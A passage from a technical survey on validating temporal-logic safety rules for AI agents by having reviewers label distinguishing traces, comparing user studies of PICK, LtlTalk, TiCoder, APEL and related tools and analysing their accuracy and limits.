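The remaining 66 outcomes were failures, which is far too many for a tool meant to confirm a safety rule. Their harm depends on how many ended with a wrong formula and how many with no formula, which the 56% figure doesn't distinguish. A reviewer who eliminates every candidate knows that something has gone wrong and can start again, but if PICK selects a wrong formula, a reviewer who has labelled a dozen traces will probably trust it.

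Participants could have judged individual traces well and still failed this often, because occasional mistakes add up over a session. Suppose that each label is right with probability 0.88, that errors are independent, and that the correct formula is lost after two downvotes. At the median numbers of labels for successful participants, the formula would survive in 75% of sessions with 8 labels, 49% with 14 and 41% with 16. The average is 55%, very close to what the study found, though this is only a rough model.

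The tool's settings may also matter as much as the quality of its traces. It required four upvotes to ensure that a formula had real support, but each extra trace was another chance to downvote the correct formula by mistake. On RedOnOff, the median number of labels was 16 for participants who succeeded and 10 for all participants. Unsuccessful sessions must therefore have tended to be shorter, perhaps because a few wrong labels eliminated every candidate before any had four upvotes. A tool could ask the reviewer to recheck the labels that count against a candidate before discarding it. PICK keeps all the labels on screen, but reviewers have to find any mistakes themselves.

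The 56% accuracy isn't comparable to the 45% that Siu and colleagues reported for people validating STL specifications, because the tasks differed. Their participants had to decide whether a specification guaranteed a win, whereas PICK's participants only judged individual traces and left the reasoning about formulas to the computer. PICK's easier task is a good argument for its design.

### Judging a robot's movements

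Danas and colleagues studied a similar judgment in 2019, as part of their work on robots that ask about ambiguous commands. They gave 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 38 tasks each. In each task, the worker saw an English command and a robot's trajectory, and decided whether the trajectory carried out the command correctly. The commands came from cases that had given trouble to earlier crowdworkers, who had seen example trajectories and tried to write a command that described them.

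The scores seemed to fall into two clusters. Thirty-six percent of the workers scored below 68%, one worker scored between 68% and 74%, and the rest scored higher. Danas and colleagues noted that an earlier study had classed about 40% of Mechanical Turk workers as disingenuous. They attributed the lower cluster to such workers and concluded that a genuine user could judge trajectories correctly 75–100% of the time.

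The explanation is plausible, because a worker who guessed on every task would score 50% on average and reach 68% only about 2% of the time, so nearly all guessers would be in the lower cluster. But many honest workers who found the task difficult would be there too. A worker with a true accuracy of 65% would score below 68% more often than not. A conscientious worker who looked for ways each trajectory fitted the command, and so accepted nearly everything, would also score about 50% if half the trajectories were correct.

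The researchers identified the disingenuous workers by their scores, not by a separate test of attention. Removing the lowest scorers always makes the rest look more accurate, and the lower end of the remaining workers' range, 75%, reflects where the gap between the clusters fell. The researchers also didn't formally test whether there were two clusters. If the excluded workers averaged 50% and the others averaged 87.5%, the midpoint of their range, the average for all 100 workers would be about 74%. The true figure for motivated users probably lies between that and the upper cluster's average.

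Danas and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because the workers were judging other people's commands. Many commented that they would have worded a command differently. People may well be better at judging trajectories against their own commands. But the comments also suggest that some commands were ambiguous, so an answer scored as wrong could be a reasonable interpretation.

### From 80% to 94–99%

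Danas and colleagues estimate that asking users about trajectories could raise a robot's accuracy on new commands from about 80% to 94–99%. They extrapolated this from separate measurements of the translator and the crowdworkers, and left a test of the complete system to future work.

They don't show the calculation, but a simple one reproduces the range. The translator's ten most likely formulas included the correct one for about 99% of commands, so questions could raise accuracy from 80% to at most 99%, a gain of 19 points. If users answer correctly 75% of the time, accuracy is 80 + 0.75 × 19, or about 94%. If they always answer correctly, it is 99%.

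This calculation assumes that users' mistakes can only prevent a rescue, and never spoil a translation that was already correct. But the robot doesn't know which translations are correct. If it asks about every command and always follows the user's answers, mistakes will affect the easy commands as well. The correct formula then has to be among the ten candidates and the user has to select it:

| Chance that the user selects the correct formula if it is available | Accuracy if mistakes affect only commands the translator got wrong | Accuracy if mistakes affect every command |
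|---|---|---|
| 75% | 94% | 74% |
| 90% | 97% | 89% |
| 100% | 99% | 99% |

At the lower end of the estimate, asking users about every command would reduce the robot's accuracy below its initial 80%. Users would have to select the correct formula at least 81% of the time for the questions to help. The robot could reduce this risk by asking only when the translator was unsure, or by giving extra weight to the translator's first choice. As translators improve, reviewers will need to be more accurate before their labels should overrule that choice.

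The crowd study also measured accuracy on single trajectories, while selecting one of ten formulas may require several judgments. If a selection took four judgments and a user was right 75% of the time on each, they would get all four right only 32% of the time. Some form of vote-counting, as in PICK, would help. Many of the ten candidates are also equivalent or impossible to satisfy, which leaves fewer trajectories to judge. Still, 75–100% is probably too optimistic a range for selecting a formula.

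### LtlTalk

LtlTalk, a tool for giving tasks to a simulated robot, uses distinguishing behaviours in a way that might make labelling easier. In *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020), the robot moves around a grid of wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured shapes. The user types a command and demonstrates it once. LtlTalk then looks for formulas that fit both, and chooses between them by asking the user about new behaviours.

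One example is the command "take one red item from (7, 4)". After the user demonstrates it, the software produces several candidates:

- Pick up one red item at that location.
- Pick up one item of any colour there.
- Pick up every red item there.
- Pick up every red item there, but cross a wet tile first.

All of these candidates fit the demonstration. LtlTalk first shows the robot picking up a green triangle at the location. The user rejects this, which eliminates the second candidate. LtlTalk then shows the robot taking one of two red items without crossing water. The user accepts, and only the first candidate remains.

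The software can change the robot's surroundings as well as its movements. It searches for a simple world and a short behaviour that separate the two highest-ranked candidates, so that the user has little to inspect. In the example, the second red item is there only to distinguish taking one red item from taking all of them. Similarly, a reviewer of agent rules could see a session with two messages when the candidates differ over the number of messages.

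LtlTalk also learns from what the user didn't do. It assumes that the user stops the demonstration as soon as the task is complete, so every shorter version must be a failure, and that the user picks up no more items than necessary. These assumptions provide rejected examples without asking the user for any, but they would be unsafe for a rule such as "never send a message without approval". If a session obeys this rule, every opening part of it does too, and treating those parts as failures would exclude the formula the user wants. Gavran and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting LtlTalk to tasks that the robot can finish.

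The software was tested on ten tasks, with five runs of each because the solver could produce different candidates each time. It found the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 questions. A user would have waited an average of 9.6 seconds in total. Before any questions, the intended formula ranked first in only 15 runs, so the questions accounted for the other 23 successes.

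These results don't include any judgments from study participants. Gavran and colleagues knew the target formula for each task and used it to check the outcome. LtlTalk found the target in all 38 runs where it was among the initial candidates, as expected when every answer is correct. The evaluation shows that the software can find useful questions and that a perfect user would need to answer only a few. It doesn't measure how often a real user would answer them correctly.

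Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose target formulas were larger than the software's size limit. Raising the limit solved one task. In the other, the command was to get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1), and the software still inferred that the robot had to visit the locations in that order. The demonstration was consistent with that order, and the command's wording did not steer the search away from it. The correct formula was not among the candidates, so even accurate labelling could not have selected it. With a second demonstration, the software recovered the correct formula.

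Roy and Huang criticise LtlTalk because its short list of candidates can leave out the intended formula. Their own method searches a much larger class, but they tested it with labels from a program that was always right. *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language* removes people from the method itself by using a language model to answer whether particular behaviours belong to a task. This may be a good way to learn a task from a clear description, but it can't settle what the person who wrote an ambiguous rule wanted. Of these systems, only PICK has evidence from people whose labels selected a temporal formula.

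## What do comparisons in other formal languages show?

PICK's study of temporal logic had no group that read the candidate formulas instead of labelling traces, so we can't tell from its 56% accuracy whether labelling helped. Prasad and colleagues included such a group when they tested PICK on regular expressions and access-control policies. Researchers who work on program and database software have also compared questions about examples with other ways of reviewing a machine's output. Participants in these studies judged short strings, access requests, test results and query outputs, not traces.

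### Reading expressions or labelling examples

Both of PICK's other studies had 50 crowdworkers in each of three conditions. The control group read a list of candidates and chose one, or answered that none was correct or that they were unsure. The other two groups labelled examples in PICK, and only one of these groups could see the candidates while labelling.

The regular-expression problems asked for patterns that match certain strings:

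- **abWords:** words made of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position.
- **Times:** valid 24-hour times.
- **Dates:** valid calendar dates.
- **VarNames:** variable names that start with a letter or an underscore.

The policy problems concerned who may read and edit a company's documents (Accounting), who may view and grade assignments (Grading), and who may use and change servers and firewalls (Technology). The table gives the percentage of people who reached the right answer and the p-value for each pair of conditions.

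| Problem | Control | Labelling, list visible | Labelling, list hidden | Control v. visible | Control v. hidden | Visible v. hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abWords | 22% | 60% | 72% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.29 |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.83 |
| VarNames | 50% | 58% | 58% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
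| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% | 0.043 | 0.070 | 1.00 |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The people who labelled examples did better than the control group on every problem, but the size of the difference varied a lot. Prasad and colleagues write that the groups did not differ significantly on Times, although their test gives p = 0.024 for the group that could not see the list. They mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The large differences on abWords and Dates would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction within each study, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Among the policies, only the difference between the control group and the hidden-list group on Accounting would remain significant.

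The policy results look more convincing together than one at a time. Over the three problems, the control group averaged 44%, compared with 65% for the group with the list visible and 67% for the group with it hidden. Each person answered three problems, so the answers aren't independent. But both differences from the control group would be significant at the 5% level even if each person's three answers were perfectly correlated.

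On the abWords problem, 19 of the 50 people in the control group chose ((a|b)b)+, which looks right because it puts a b in every second position. But it matches letters in pairs, so it rejects every word of odd length, including "aba", which the rule allows. Someone reading the expression has to think of trying an odd length to notice this, while someone asked to label "aba" only has to check one letter.

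This advantage can disappear, as in the VarNames problem, where labelling helped little. One wrong candidate differs from the correct one only on strings made entirely of underscores, so only a label for a string such as "_" or "__" can separate them. Such strings are valid names under the description, but they don't look like names. That may be why labelling helped so little, though Prasad and colleagues do not test this explanation.

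Thirteen members of the control group said they regularly used regular expressions, and none of them solved both abWords and Dates. Any 13 people with the group's average accuracy would have had nearly an even chance of the same result, but it does suggest that regular users were not much better than everyone else.

The control group did roughly what people do with a language model's output, but the task was hard. They had only the text of each candidate, with no software to run it and no explanation in English. Prasad and colleagues couldn't measure time reliably on the crowdwork site, so labelling may have improved results partly by making people spend longer on each problem. On the other hand, they kept the policies short so that the control group could cope. Real policies can cover hundreds of roles, and few people would read several versions of one carefully.

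### When every candidate is wrong

In the Dates problem, all four candidates were wrong, and nobody told the participants. The correct response in the control group was to say that all four were wrong, and in PICK it was to eliminate them all. The LTL study included no problem like this.

Only 13 of the 50 people in the control group recognised that no candidate was correct. Five were unsure, and the other 32 chose a wrong expression. The most popular, with 19 votes, was a long pattern that has the month lengths the wrong way round, so it accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. It also rejects 29 February in every year. The pattern looks careful because it treats months of different lengths separately, but seeing how it handled either 31 April or 31 January would have exposed the mistake.

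In the two labelling groups, 70% and 66% of people eliminated all the candidates. These figures probably overstate how many people understood what was wrong, because careless labelling can also eliminate every candidate, and even random labelling would often have been scored as correct on this problem. But mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole result. On the other three problems, at most 42% of either labelling group failed, and those failures may not all have been mistaken eliminations.

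The same tendency caused errors in the policy study. A correct policy was always available, yet people in each labelling group were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate. Prasad and colleagues noticed this only after the study and did not test it for significance. They point out that the control group's mistakes were more dangerous, because those people ended up with a policy that was subtly wrong. The control group seemed to prefer policies that allowed either strictly more or strictly less than the rule. A policy that allows more gives people access they should not have, and nobody may notice for a long time.

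Eliminating a correct candidate still wastes the reviewer's effort, and a reviewer who does so twice may simply accept the next formula.

### Keeping the candidates in view

A reviewer who can read some of the notation might want to see the candidate formulas while labelling. The formulas could help an expert see what an example is testing, but they could also reinforce a misreading or distract from the example.

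Prasad and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups with and without the list on any of the seven problems. This is weak evidence that the list makes no difference, because with 50 people in each group, accuracy had to differ by about 20 percentage points to reach significance. A moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The group without the list was 18 points ahead on Times. It was also ahead on abWords, Accounting and Technology, but slightly behind on Dates and Grading.

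People wanted the list whether or not it helped them. In each of the two regular-expression groups that labelled examples, 44 of 50 said seeing the candidates was or would be useful. But even experienced users were wary of relying on the list alone. Of the ten experienced users in the visible-list group, six said they would have chosen confidently on every problem without testing examples, compared with two of 14 in the hidden-list group.

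TiCoder, a system for checking code written by language models, generates several versions of a function and a set of tests, then asks the user about tests on which the versions disagree. For example, if the user asks for the elements that two lists share, a test can settle whether the result should contain duplicates. The user's answers rule out some versions, and the user then reads the rest.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Each programmer did three tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five versions of a function, only one of them correct. One assistant showed all five immediately. Another first asked whether two tests should pass, and a third asked the programmer to supply the tests' expected outputs.

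| Measure | No questions | Judge two tests | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged correctly | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cognitive load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The programmers were significantly more accurate when they judged tests than when they went straight to the code (p = 0.001). Supplying outputs did not improve accuracy significantly. Both kinds of question reduced reported effort, but the differences in time and confidence were not significant. *Intent Formalization* (2026) cites the study as evidence from 15 professional developers, but Fakhoury and colleagues list nine of the 15 as working in academia.

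The shorter list explains little of this gain, because correct answers to the two tests still left three or four versions to read, which raised the chance of a correct random guess only from 20% to 25–33%. The tests probably also helped people understand the task. One task involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and programmers without tests struggled to ask what this meant until they had made up an example. If the same is true of temporal logic, a distinguishing trace could help people who go on to read the formula as well as those who can't read it.

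The study also shows that how people are asked can affect their answers. One test gave 0 as the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw this answer agreed with it, but half of the people who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Judging an answer was clearly easier than producing one, but Fakhoury and colleagues add that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had suggested it. In another task, both tests proposed wrong outputs, and everyone who judged them rejected them.

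### English descriptions or questions about examples

None of the experiments so far gave the comparison group a description of the candidates in English. Mayer, Soares and colleagues came closer in their 2015 paper, *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*. They studied software that learns to extract data from a document. The user highlights a few pieces of text, such as author names in a bibliography, and the software looks for a program that extracts the rest. An enormous number of programs can fit a few highlights, so the user needs a way to find the right one.

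Mayer and colleagues compared three interfaces:

- **Basic:** the user sees what the current program extracts and can highlight more text to correct it.
- **Program navigation:** the user can also read the program in English and replace any part of it with one of several alternatives.
- **Conversational clarification:** the software also finds a place where the current program and a rival would extract different text, and asks which of the two, if either, is right.

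Twenty-nine people used each interface on one of three files: a list of banks, a page of search results for chairs, and a log from a biology experiment. Their programming experience ranged from none to almost 20 years. The researchers rotated the interfaces so that each one appeared with every file, and measured errors at 31 places in the files where they knew mistakes were likely. They did not tell participants about their errors.

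People made fewer errors with clarification questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01). Program navigation also seemed to reduce errors, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). Mayer and colleagues describe both reductions as significant, although 0.06 is above the usual threshold. More importantly, they found no significant difference between the questions and the English descriptions. No interface was significantly faster or slower than the basic one.

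People rated the questions more useful than program navigation, at 5.4 versus 4.2 out of 7. Fifteen people rated the questions higher, and four preferred navigation. They were also somewhat more confident in results they reached by answering questions (p = 0.07), while navigation made no significant difference to confidence. Neither feature significantly increased their trust that the program would work on other files, although that question is closer to what a reviewer of a general rule has to decide.

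The features differed most in how many people used them. The software opened the relevant tab automatically, but only 13 of the 29 participants used the English descriptions, compared with 27 who used the questions. Nine of those 13 did not report using the alternatives. One participant found the program understandable but could not see how to change it. This makes it hard to say what reduced the errors in the navigation condition. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may have looked at the screen for longer and noticed more.

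This is useful evidence that people answer a specific question more readily than they inspect a description, but it isn't a good test of prose. The English came from templates and included phrases such as "ending at the first occurrence of end of Camel Case in the second line." A current language model would write something much easier to read. People who got the question were also shown a disagreement directly, while people who got the description had to work out which part was wrong. A fairer comparison would use a prose question about the same disagreement, such as "Should the result include the author's initials?"

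Everyone also saw the extracted text highlighted in their own document, so even the people who read English saw examples. More than 50 people who started the study did not finish it. Mayer and colleagues counted the errors in any tasks these people completed, but the ratings come only from the 29 who finished.

### When an example is hard to judge

A chosen example helps only if the reviewer can work out the right answer. This is harder for database queries than for strings, because a query's result depends on a whole database. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a system called APEL. A language model translates an English question into several candidate queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. APEL then builds a tiny database on which the candidates give different results, and asks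 a person which result answers the question.

One of their examples asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. If Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, the query returns "Alice", an error that is obvious in the result but hard to see in the SQL.

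APEL chooses a database i by its expected information gain:

IG(i) = H(p) − E[H(p after the answer)]

In this formula, p is the current probability of each candidate, H measures the remaining uncertainty, and E averages over the answers the person might give. The initial probabilities come from how often the language model produced each candidate. Suppose a translator assigns probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30% to readings A, B and C of the message rule. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, labelling the idle session T1 has an expected gain of 0.47 bits, because it tests only whether the unlikely reading B is correct. Labelling T2, which has one approval and two messages, has an expected gain of 0.88 bits, so a tool using this method would ask about T2 first.

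APEL generates many large random databases and keeps the most informative. It then repeatedly deletes 5% of the records while trying to preserve the information gain. The final database is limited to 30 records and usually has far fewer. APEL also avoids strange data where it can, because people found it confusing to see the United States listed in Asia or to take the maximum of an empty column.

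APEL lowers the probability of candidates that disagree with an answer but keeps them in consideration, so a wrong answer does not eliminate a candidate. The size of the reduction depends on the person's expected reliability. The initial assumption was that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. In the example above, a reviewer who rejected T2 would raise the probability that reading C is correct from 30% to about 71%, and A and B would remain possible.

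Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. On average, two or three students answered questions about each of 240 English requests. Each student saw about two databases per request, with an average of eight records. The students chose the correct result 72% of the time. APEL then combined their answers and used their disagreements to estimate how reliable each student was.

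| Difficulty of the request | Language model's first choice | One student | All students combined | Original experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 75% | 83% | 93% |
| Medium | 65% | 71% | 80% | 78% |
| Hard | 43% | 65% | 73% | 63% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 49% | 47% | 50% |
| All | 59% | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Although the students couldn't read the code, combined they did as well as the database experts who had written the queries. The experts had made subtle mistakes of the kind that examples reveal. For instance, one query for the youngest person returned only one name when two people were tied.

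The comparison with the experts needs some caution, because two of the researchers used APEL to decide which expert answers were wrong, and they corrected 61 of the 240. The answer key could still contain errors that APEL's databases did not expose. However, the lead contact for the original dataset endorsed the corrections. The study also had no group of students who read English descriptions of the queries, so its main baseline is the language model's first choice.

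The results for one student are the most relevant to a person checking their own rule. Accuracy rose eight points overall but fell slightly on easy requests, where the model was already right 78% of the time. The method discarded every query that disagreed with the student, so a single mistake could eliminate a correct query. A reviewer working alone may therefore benefit less from answering questions than the 75% figure implies, particularly when the translator is good.

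The students had most trouble when they had to calculate the answer. Some requests required them to add numbers such as 170,115 and 50,456, or to average eight nine-digit values, and having few records did not make this easier. Other requests were ambiguous. When asked how many friends Kyle had, students wasted time guessing what the request meant because the database contained two students named Kyle. Some students also found the work boring and said they would not want to do it again.

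Using real databases would have been worse, because the sample databases supplied with the requests contained about 33,000 records on average, far too many for a person to check. Prasad and colleagues cite large outputs and totals over big tables among their reasons for not applying PICK to SQL. An access request, by contrast, does not get bigger as the policy grows, because it always consists of a requester, an action and a resource.

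### From strings and tables to traces

The case for labelling traces is strongest when the alternative is reading LTL formulas directly. Labelling helped people choose regular expressions and policies, even though many programmers have seen such notation before. LTL is less familiar, and the studies of misconceptions show that even trained people misread it. There is little reason to expect people to choose better from a list of LTL formulas than the control groups did from their lists.

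The abWords problem is the closest analogy to reviewing traces. A finite trace is a string whose "letters" are states, and the words in abWords had no familiar meaning, so people had to check them position by position. Labelling also helped most on this problem. Dates and times are a weaker analogy because a person can recognise 31 April as wrong without working through a rule.

Traces may still be harder to label than these examples. With the list hidden, people using PICK averaged 70% on regular expressions, 67% on policies and 56% on LTL. The problems and the number of candidates also differed, so traces may not be why the LTL figure is lower. But reviewers do have to remember more when they label a trace. To judge the last message in {approve} {send} {} {send}, they have to remember that the user approved once and that the agent has already used that approval. In a session with 20 events,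 keeping track of this would start to resemble the arithmetic that APEL's students struggled with.

The number of states is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a trace is. Zhong and colleagues suggest estimating the mental steps an answer requires instead of counting records. A tool for traces could similarly choose ones where the approval and the message it permits are close together, and leave out irrelevant events. It could also start from a real session and change one event, as Mayer and colleagues took their questions from the user's own document.

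Temporal logic has a clear advantage over SQL and ordinary code because a complete search over LTL traces either finds one that distinguishes the candidates or proves that there is none. TiCoder's questions are limited to tests that a language model wrote, and APEL treats two queries as the same if they agree on 1,000 random databases, so both can miss a difference between candidates.

The strings, requests and tables in these studies were all complete when people saw them, so none resembled an infinite trace. To reject T1 because the user never approves, a reviewer has to understand that the picture shows an endless run, not just the start of one. Many people would probably assume that the approval was still to come. Rules about agent sessions can avoid this difficulty by using LTLf and clearly marking where the session ends, but rules for systems that run indefinitely cannot.

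## What can the traces miss, and when is prose still needed?

A reviewer can label every trace correctly and still end up with the wrong formula. Distinguishing traces show where the candidates disagree, so they may not reveal a mistake they all share. The traces also contain only the chosen propositions, and the reviewer has to know what those mean. Prose can fill some of these gaps, but it can also bring back the ambiguity the traces were supposed to remove.

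### Errors that every candidate shares

A, B and C are all wrong for a reviewer who wants the approval to come strictly before the first message. The reviewer can label T1 and T2 without noticing this, because neither trace contains an approval and a message in the same state. The tool needs a fourth candidate, such as ¬send W (approve ∧ ¬send). This formula rejects the one-state session {approve, send}, which A accepts, so a search for disagreements can then show the reviewer that session.

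Asking the same language model for more candidates may not help, because Prasad and colleagues warn that a model may have picked up the misconceptions of the people whose formulas it learned from. They make a similar objection to tools that use one model to check another. Candidates based on known misconceptions would add more variety, but the catalogue of misconceptions covers misreadings of operators, so it would not help with the retail rule that Kamath and colleagues formalised. Their printed formula leaves out identification by name and zip code. If every candidate had the same omission, no disagreement between them would reveal it.

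Labelling examples can reveal that every candidate in a list is wrong, as it often did in the Dates problem for regular expressions. But the four patterns in that problem had different faults, so the strings on which they disagreed also exposed their errors.

Some errors cannot be expressed in the available propositions. Suppose the user approves a message to a colleague, and the agent then sends a different message to a customer. The trace is {approve} {send}, the same as if the agent had sent the approved message, so every formula over *approve* and *send* has the same truth value for both sessions. A reviewer who accepts the trace is probably imagining the session in which the agent sent the approved message.

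Using separate propositions for each message solves this problem. With two messages, a formula that lets any approval permit any message accepts the trace {approve1} {send2}, while ¬send2 W approve2 rejects it. However, someone first has to realise that the distinction matters. Going from two propositions to four also increases the number of possible states from four to sixteen, which makes the traces harder to read and the search larger.

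LTL formulas also have a fixed set of propositions, so this approach cannot give every message its own proposition if the number of messages is unlimited. A developer could instead define one proposition, *unapproved*, to mean that the agent sends a message the user has not approved. The rule is then G ¬unapproved, but the difficult decisions are now in the program that compares messages with approvals. If the agent corrects a typo after the user approves the text, that program determines whether the approval still counts, and no trace of the formula will show how.

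Sometimes the logic cannot express the rule a reviewer wants. For example, a reviewer might want approvals to accumulate, so that two approvals permit two messages, no matter when the agent sends them. This reviewer rejects T2 and accepts {approve} {approve} {send} {send}. The rejection counts against A, and the acceptance counts against C. An LTL formula can count up to a fixed maximum, but none can express the full rule, because checking it requires counting without limit.

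The labels can show that something is wrong with the candidates, but not that the problem is the logic itself, which the translator could explain in a sentence. Prasad and colleagues found that language models sometimes warn that a formal language can't express a task, such as parsing HTML with a regular expression. PICK passes these warnings on to the user.

### When only one candidate is left

Once only one candidate remains, there are no disagreements left to show. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a user with a critical rule may want to keep labelling traces, both those the remaining formula accepts and those it rejects, to understand the formula rather than finish quickly.

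Accepted and rejected traces expose different errors. A formula is too permissive if it accepts a trace the reviewer would forbid, and too strict if it rejects one the reviewer would allow. A tool that showed only accepted traces could therefore never reveal that a rule blocks legitimate behaviour.

This check can find errors even when nobody has thought of the right candidate. Suppose A is the only candidate, but the reviewer wants C. The automata for the two readings show that A accepts 43 of the 64 possible finite traces with three states, and C rejects nine of those 43. A tool that picked one of those 43 at random would have about a 21% chance of exposing the error, or 69% with five independent picks. The chance would be much smaller for an error that affected far fewer traces, and the reviewer would still have to label the trace correctly.

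Rejected traces are less useful if they are obviously wrong. Dyer and colleagues faced this problem when they created invalid diagrams for their study of hidden rules. A diagram that fails the rules as a whole can break several of them at once, or make no sense at all, for instance by treating a creature as food. They therefore looked for diagrams that broke one rule and satisfied all the others. If the rules are C₁ to Cₙ, a diagram that breaks only rule i satisfies:

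C₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Cᵢ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

The same method works for reading C, which has two parts. The trace {send} {} breaks only the first part, because the agent sends its first message without approval. The trace {approve} {send} {send} breaks only the second, because the agent sends another message without a fresh approval. The reviewer can therefore judge one condition at a time. But these near misses can only test conditions that the formula already contains. If A is the last candidate, a trace that breaks its only condition won't get the reviewer asked about second messages.

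Dyer and colleagues found evidence that invalid examples help people judge new diagrams, but the advantage seemed smaller for the most complex set of rules. In a final test, participants had to choose the real rules from eight English statements, and how they had been shown the diagrams made no significant difference for any of the three sets. Seeing invalid examples may therefore help people judge further examples without making them noticeably better at recognising the rule in words.

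Seven students who had taken a formal methods course also worked through the task aloud. When they saw an invalid diagram, they guessed which rule it broke and then checked that no valid diagram broke the same rule. This worked less well on a larger model, because they had to guess the right rule from many possibilities. A carefully chosen pair of valid and invalid diagrams could help them find it. A reviewer should already know the rule, but might use a similar comparison to work out which condition a trace tests.

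### Random traces

Random traces can also expose a mistake shared by all the candidates, because a tool can choose them without looking at any formula. Roy and Huang also use random traces to get a statistical guarantee. They fix the final formula, draw P new traces independently from a stated distribution, and ask the teacher to label them. If the formula agrees with all P labels, Roy and Huang bound its error, which is the share of traces in that distribution on which it differs from the intended rule.

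The argument is short. If the error is greater than ε, the chance that P independent traces all miss it is at most (1 − ε)ᴾ, which is no more than e^(−εP). Setting this equal to δ, the risk we are willing to take, gives:

ε = ln(1/δ) / P

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Sixty agreeing labels therefore give an error bound of about 3/60, or 5%. A formula with a larger error would agree with all 60 labels less than 5% of the time.

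| Random traces labelled | Error bound at 95% confidence | Chance of catching a formula that is wrong on 0.2% of traces |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 4% |
| 60 | 5% | 11% |
| 300 | 1% | 45% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 95% |

The last column shows why random checks did so badly in some of the experiments. On free traces, 30 tests exposed 38 of the 44 wrong formulas and 60 exposed all of them. In the simulated environments, 60 tests exposed only the 3 of 135 mentioned earlier, and 300 exposed only 21: all 15 in DoorKey, 6 of the 105 in Office world and none of the 15 in Taxi. The rest were wrong on an estimated 0.2% of executions at most, too rarely for the 300 tests to expose them.

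These results do not contradict the guarantee, because a formula can have a tiny error rate and still be wrong. But for a safety rule, the rare cases may matter most. In only one session in a thousand, an agent might send a second message after a single approval, but that message could do serious harm. The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. It gives little assurance if the agent starts to behave differently, or if someone manipulates it into behaviour that was previously rare.

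Labelling also takes a lot of work, because a person would have to judge all 60 traces. Dyer and colleagues recorded how many examples students on an introductory course chose to view across about 41,000 runs of a modelling tool. When the students looked at more than one, they viewed a median of five and rarely more than 12. Someone approving a safety rule might be more patient, but could still mislabel some traces. If each label had a 99% chance of being right, a correct formula would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of the 60 tests.

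When the intended formula is in the class being searched, the exhaustive rule described earlier is a safeguard that takes much less work than checking random traces. Random traces are more useful when the intended formula may be outside that class, though even then a reviewer might learn more from traces of real sessions, particularly unusual ones, than from arbitrary combinations of events.

### Unsettled intentions and misread traces

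The methods described so far assume the reviewer knows what the rule should allow. Prasad and colleagues describe human intentions as "elastic", which is one reason they do not require each question to be the most informative one. A person who has never considered an idle session may accept T1 today and reject it tomorrow. The label then records a decision made on the spot rather than a view the person held when writing the rule.

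Making reviewers decide can be good, because the software will enforce one answer whether or not anyone chose it. But they may need to know the consequences first. A reviewer might reject T1 because they expect a normal session to include an approval, then change their mind when they learn that the monitor would report every idle session as a violation.

Some of PICK's participants answered "unsure", but participants rarely changed an earlier label. Prasad and colleagues expect people with a real interest in the result to change labels more often, but this remains untested.

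Contradictory labels may alert the tool to a problem, but a reviewer who consistently misreads the picture can give labels that fit a wrong formula perfectly. For example, one who ignores the arrow on every lasso will treat infinite traces as finite. PICK can highlight differences between two examples, which helps people notice a changed event, but they still have to understand what the arrow means. A tool could show two or three turns of the loop and state in words that the last segment repeats forever. It could also start with practice questions that have known answers and re-explain the notation to anyone who gets them wrong.

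The name of a proposition can mislead people in the same way. A reviewer may assume that *approve* means the user has read and accepted the exact text, while the program sets it to true when the user types "okay" about anything. *Send* might become true when the agent calls the email tool, or only when the email server accepts the message. Even if the reviewer's labels are consistent and select the right formula for the meaning they have in mind, the deployed rule will be wrong if the program uses a different meaning.

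A written definition beside each proposition would help, but definitions have borderline cases too. Before the reviewer judges any traces, a tool could therefore test the definition by showing them extracts from real conversations and asking whether each one counts as an approval.

The monitor must also interpret the formula the same way the reviewing tool does. Prasad and colleagues point out that the same regular expression can match different strings in different software. Temporal logic has a similar problem at the end of a session. With the ordinary "next" operator, reading C accepts {approve} {send} if endless idle states follow, but rejects it as a finite trace. The reviewing tool and the monitor should therefore use the same definition of a trace and of every operator.

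### Reasons, scope and hints in words

Prose can express things that the propositions leave out. A rule's author might explain that the rule is meant to stop the agent from contacting customers without the user's knowledge. A reviewer could infer from this that an idle session is harmless and that approving one message shouldn't permit a different one. The author can also limit the rule to external email, name the people who may approve a message, or make an exception for automatic replies. A trace could show these distinctions only if someone added propositions for them.

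When a reviewer rejects a trace, a short explanation can also be more useful than the label alone. A reviewer might reject T2 because "the second message had no approval" or because "the agent sent both messages too quickly." The first reason supports reading C, while the second requires a time limit that none of the candidates contains.

Roy and Huang add explanations of this kind to their learner. It asks the teacher about five possible problems:

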